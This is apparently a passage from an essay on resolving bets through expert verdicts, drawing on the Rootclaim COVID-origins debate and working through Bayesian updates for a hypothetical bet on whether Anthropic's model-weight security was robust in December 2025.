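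The debate took place over three video sessions. In each, both sides argued for an hour and a half and then answered questions for three hours. They began with the earliest cases. Miller pointed out that the first confirmed patient was a vendor at a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals, and that about half of the next forty cases also had links to the market. Wilf replied that doctors had looked harder for cases there, and that a crowded market could have amplified an outbreak that started elsewhere.

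The second session covered genetics, and the biotech entrepreneur Yuri Deigin took Wilf's place. He argued that the virus's furin cleavage site, a feature that helps it infect human airways, looked like the product of research proposed by scientists in Wuhan and the United States. Miller said an engineer would have been unlikely to choose that design. In the last session, the two sides discussed how to combine the evidence.

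Each judge could have declared a draw, but both decided in favour of a natural origin. Stansifer explained his decision in 30,000 words and van Treuren in 10,000. Both included a probability calculation and expressed doubts about the method. Alexander and another observer also made calculations. All four results strongly favoured a natural origin, but they differed by up to a factor of 50. Adding Wilf's and Miller's figures widened the range to 23 orders of magnitude, although Alexander later accepted in *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate* that Miller had offered his most extreme odds as a joke.

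The four neutral calculations differed, but they all supported the same verdict. Such differences would matter much more for the question about Anthropic, where 40% counts as "not robust" and 60% as "robust". The odds at those two limits differ by a factor of only 2.25, so two careful experts could easily reach opposite verdicts.

### The loser's objections

Wilf (2024), in *Rootclaim’s COVID-19 Origins debate results*, complained that the judges had penalised him for being cautious. He thought he could have argued that the odds against the furin cleavage site arising naturally were a million to one, but he claimed only 20 to one to allow for mistakes in his own reasoning. Miller claimed that a leaked virus had a one in 10,000 chance of first appearing at the market. Wilf argued that when the judges could not tell who was right, they ended up with something like an average of the two sides'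 numbers, which favoured Miller.

This is a reasonable warning about combining numbers from people who allow for error to different degrees. But both judges treated their calculations as secondary, so this problem probably doesn't explain the verdict. Wilf also thought that Miller's memory and quickness had counted for too much, and said he would prefer a written debate with more feedback from the judges. A panel that works from a written file should reduce a quick speaker's advantage. Feedback is riskier, because each side could adjust its case to suit the judges' latest thoughts. If the experts have questions for the bettors, the organiser should send the same questions to both sides.

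Wilf respected the decision, but the announcement came late because he wanted the judges to revise parts of their written reasons that he thought were wrong. Under the steps above, he could have published his objections after paying, but he could not have used them to appeal.

### Whether observers changed their minds

A prediction market on who would win the debate opened at 70% for Wilf and moved towards Miller as the videos came out. Over the same period, a separate market on whether covid had come from a laboratory fell only from about 70% to 60%. Alexander suggests the bettors may have thought Miller was a better debater without thinking he was right, or that most of them had not watched the videos.

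Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in favour of a natural origin would justify the fall from 70% to 60%. Alexander went from about even to 90% for a natural origin, a ratio of nine. He had watched 15 hours of argument, and most of that shift presumably came from the evidence. In an online discussion before the verdict, someone who had read only summaries said that a loss for Rootclaim would not lower a 90% belief in a leak below 80%. Published reasons are therefore likely to be more persuasive than the result alone for people who can't follow the whole argument.

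Two years after the judges settled the bet, informed people still disagreed about the answer. Rootclaim had raised its probability of a laboratory leak by the end of the debate. Weissman's *Open Letter to Scott Alexander* continued to dispute Alexander's calculation. *This is Going to Surprise Some People* (Turley, 2026) quotes Ashish Jha, a former covid official in the Biden White House, who once thought a natural origin almost certain and now considers a leak more likely.

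### How far the verdict should move each side

Suppose the critic puts the chance that Anthropic's defences would fail at 0.80, and the doubter puts it at 0.30. They bet on the verdict of one expert, who has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. If she says "not robust", the likelihood ratio is 3, so the critic's odds of failure rise from 4:1 to 12:1 and the doubter's from 3:7 to 9:7. If she says "robust", both divide their odds by 7.

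| | Critic's probability that the defences would fail | Doubter's probability that the defences would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Before the verdict | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| After "not robust" | 0.92 | 0.56 |
| After "robust" | 0.36 | 0.06 |

If the verdict is "not robust", the doubter should pay and admit that the defences are slightly more likely to fail than to hold. He need not agree with the critic, and their estimates still differ by 36 percentage points. If the verdict is "robust", the critic should pay and accept that the defences would probably hold, though the two estimates still differ by 30 points.

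If an expert condemns 70% of sound systems, a verdict of "not robust" has a likelihood ratio of only 9/7. Someone who started at 0.50 would move to 0.56. A bettor could lose money on that verdict and still have little reason to change his mind.

A panel's verdict can be just as weak as evidence. If three independent experts with the original rates split two to one for "not robust", the doubter should raise his probability only from 0.30 to 0.36. If all three say "not robust", he should raise it to 0.92.

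The loser may want to dismiss the expert as unreliable afterwards, but this is harder if he has already published the rates he expected. If the doubter had really expected a false-alarm rate of 0.7, he would have put the chance of "not robust" at 0.76 instead of 0.48, and he and the critic would have had almost nothing to bet on.

Each bettor can also write down in advance what he or she will believe after each verdict. The critic's two figures, weighted by the chance she gives each verdict, have to average out to her present belief:

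0.78 × 0.92 + 0.22 × 0.36 ≈ 0.80.

If winning would make her more confident, losing therefore has to make her less confident. Anyone who would have counted a win for Rootclaim as evidence of a leak should have counted its loss as evidence against one. Wilf could still end up more confident without contradicting himself if what he learned while preparing outweighed the verdict, but he would need to explain what he had learned.

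### What the winner may claim

If the critic wins the bet on the defence question, she may say something like this:

Two of the three experts judged from the agreed file that, on 1 December 2025, Anthropic's defences were not robust against a team of ten sent by a senior executive of a compute provider. They put the probability that the defences were robust at 30% and 35%, while the third expert put it at 65%.

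She cannot say that Anthropic broke its policy, because that also depends on the wording and breach questions. She cannot say that ordinary criminals could steal the weights either, because the experts considered a much stronger attacker.

If the doubter wins, he can say that the panel thought the defences would probably stop at least nine out of ten such attempts, but he can't claim that the panel cleared Anthropic of every security concern or that the company's defences are good enough today. If the experts saw only public documents, both he and the company should say so whenever they cite the result.

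Winning also doesn't show that someone is a much better forecaster. The critic had given "not robust" a probability of 0.78 and the doubter 0.48, so that verdict was only 1.6 times as likely under her forecast as under his. If the bet is void, neither side may claim anything about the defences.

### When later evidence should override the verdict

A full audit should replace the panel's verdict if the auditors examined the same threat on the same date and had better access. Suppose that, after a verdict of "not robust", auditors who are right 95% of the time conclude that the defences were robust. If their errors are independent of the expert's, the critic's probability that the defences were not robust should fall from 0.92 to 0.39, and the doubter's from 0.56 to 0.06. An audit against a general security standard shouldn't have this effect.

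A theft should count heavily if the thieves resembled the team in the question, but it wouldn't be conclusive, because even defences that meet the standard may let one attempt in ten succeed. If defences below the standard would let half succeed, a theft on the first known attempt is five times as probable when the defences are not robust. A doubter who put the probability that they are not robust at 0.06 after a "robust" verdict should then raise it to 0.23. A theft by state hackers using a previously unknown flaw would be much weaker evidence of the danger from a provider's executives.

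A year without a theft is very weak evidence that the lab's defences are robust. Habryka estimates a chance of about 6% that any of the three cloud companies would think an attempt worth the risk. If 85% of attempts would succeed against weak defences and 10% against robust ones, a year without a theft should move someone from 50% to only about 49% that the defences are weak, even if every theft became public.

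How a later disclosure affects the verdict depends on the experts' reasons. An expert may have said that a certain kind of contract would change her answer. If Anthropic later publishes such a contract, and it was in force on the date in the question, readers should treat her verdict as reversed. Controls that Anthropic added in 2026 can make the verdict less relevant to its present defences, but they don't make it wrong about December 2025.

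An informed person's change of mind is weaker evidence when the reasons stay private. In the passage Turley quotes, Jha attributes his new view to information he had learned and seen. If a former security employee said something similar about Anthropic, readers could count it as one more expert opinion but could not check it against the panel's file.

None of this evidence should change who gets paid, or the bet would never end. Instead, the bettors can agree to publish new probabilities, with a sentence on what changed their minds, whenever an audit, a theft or an important disclosure comes to light.
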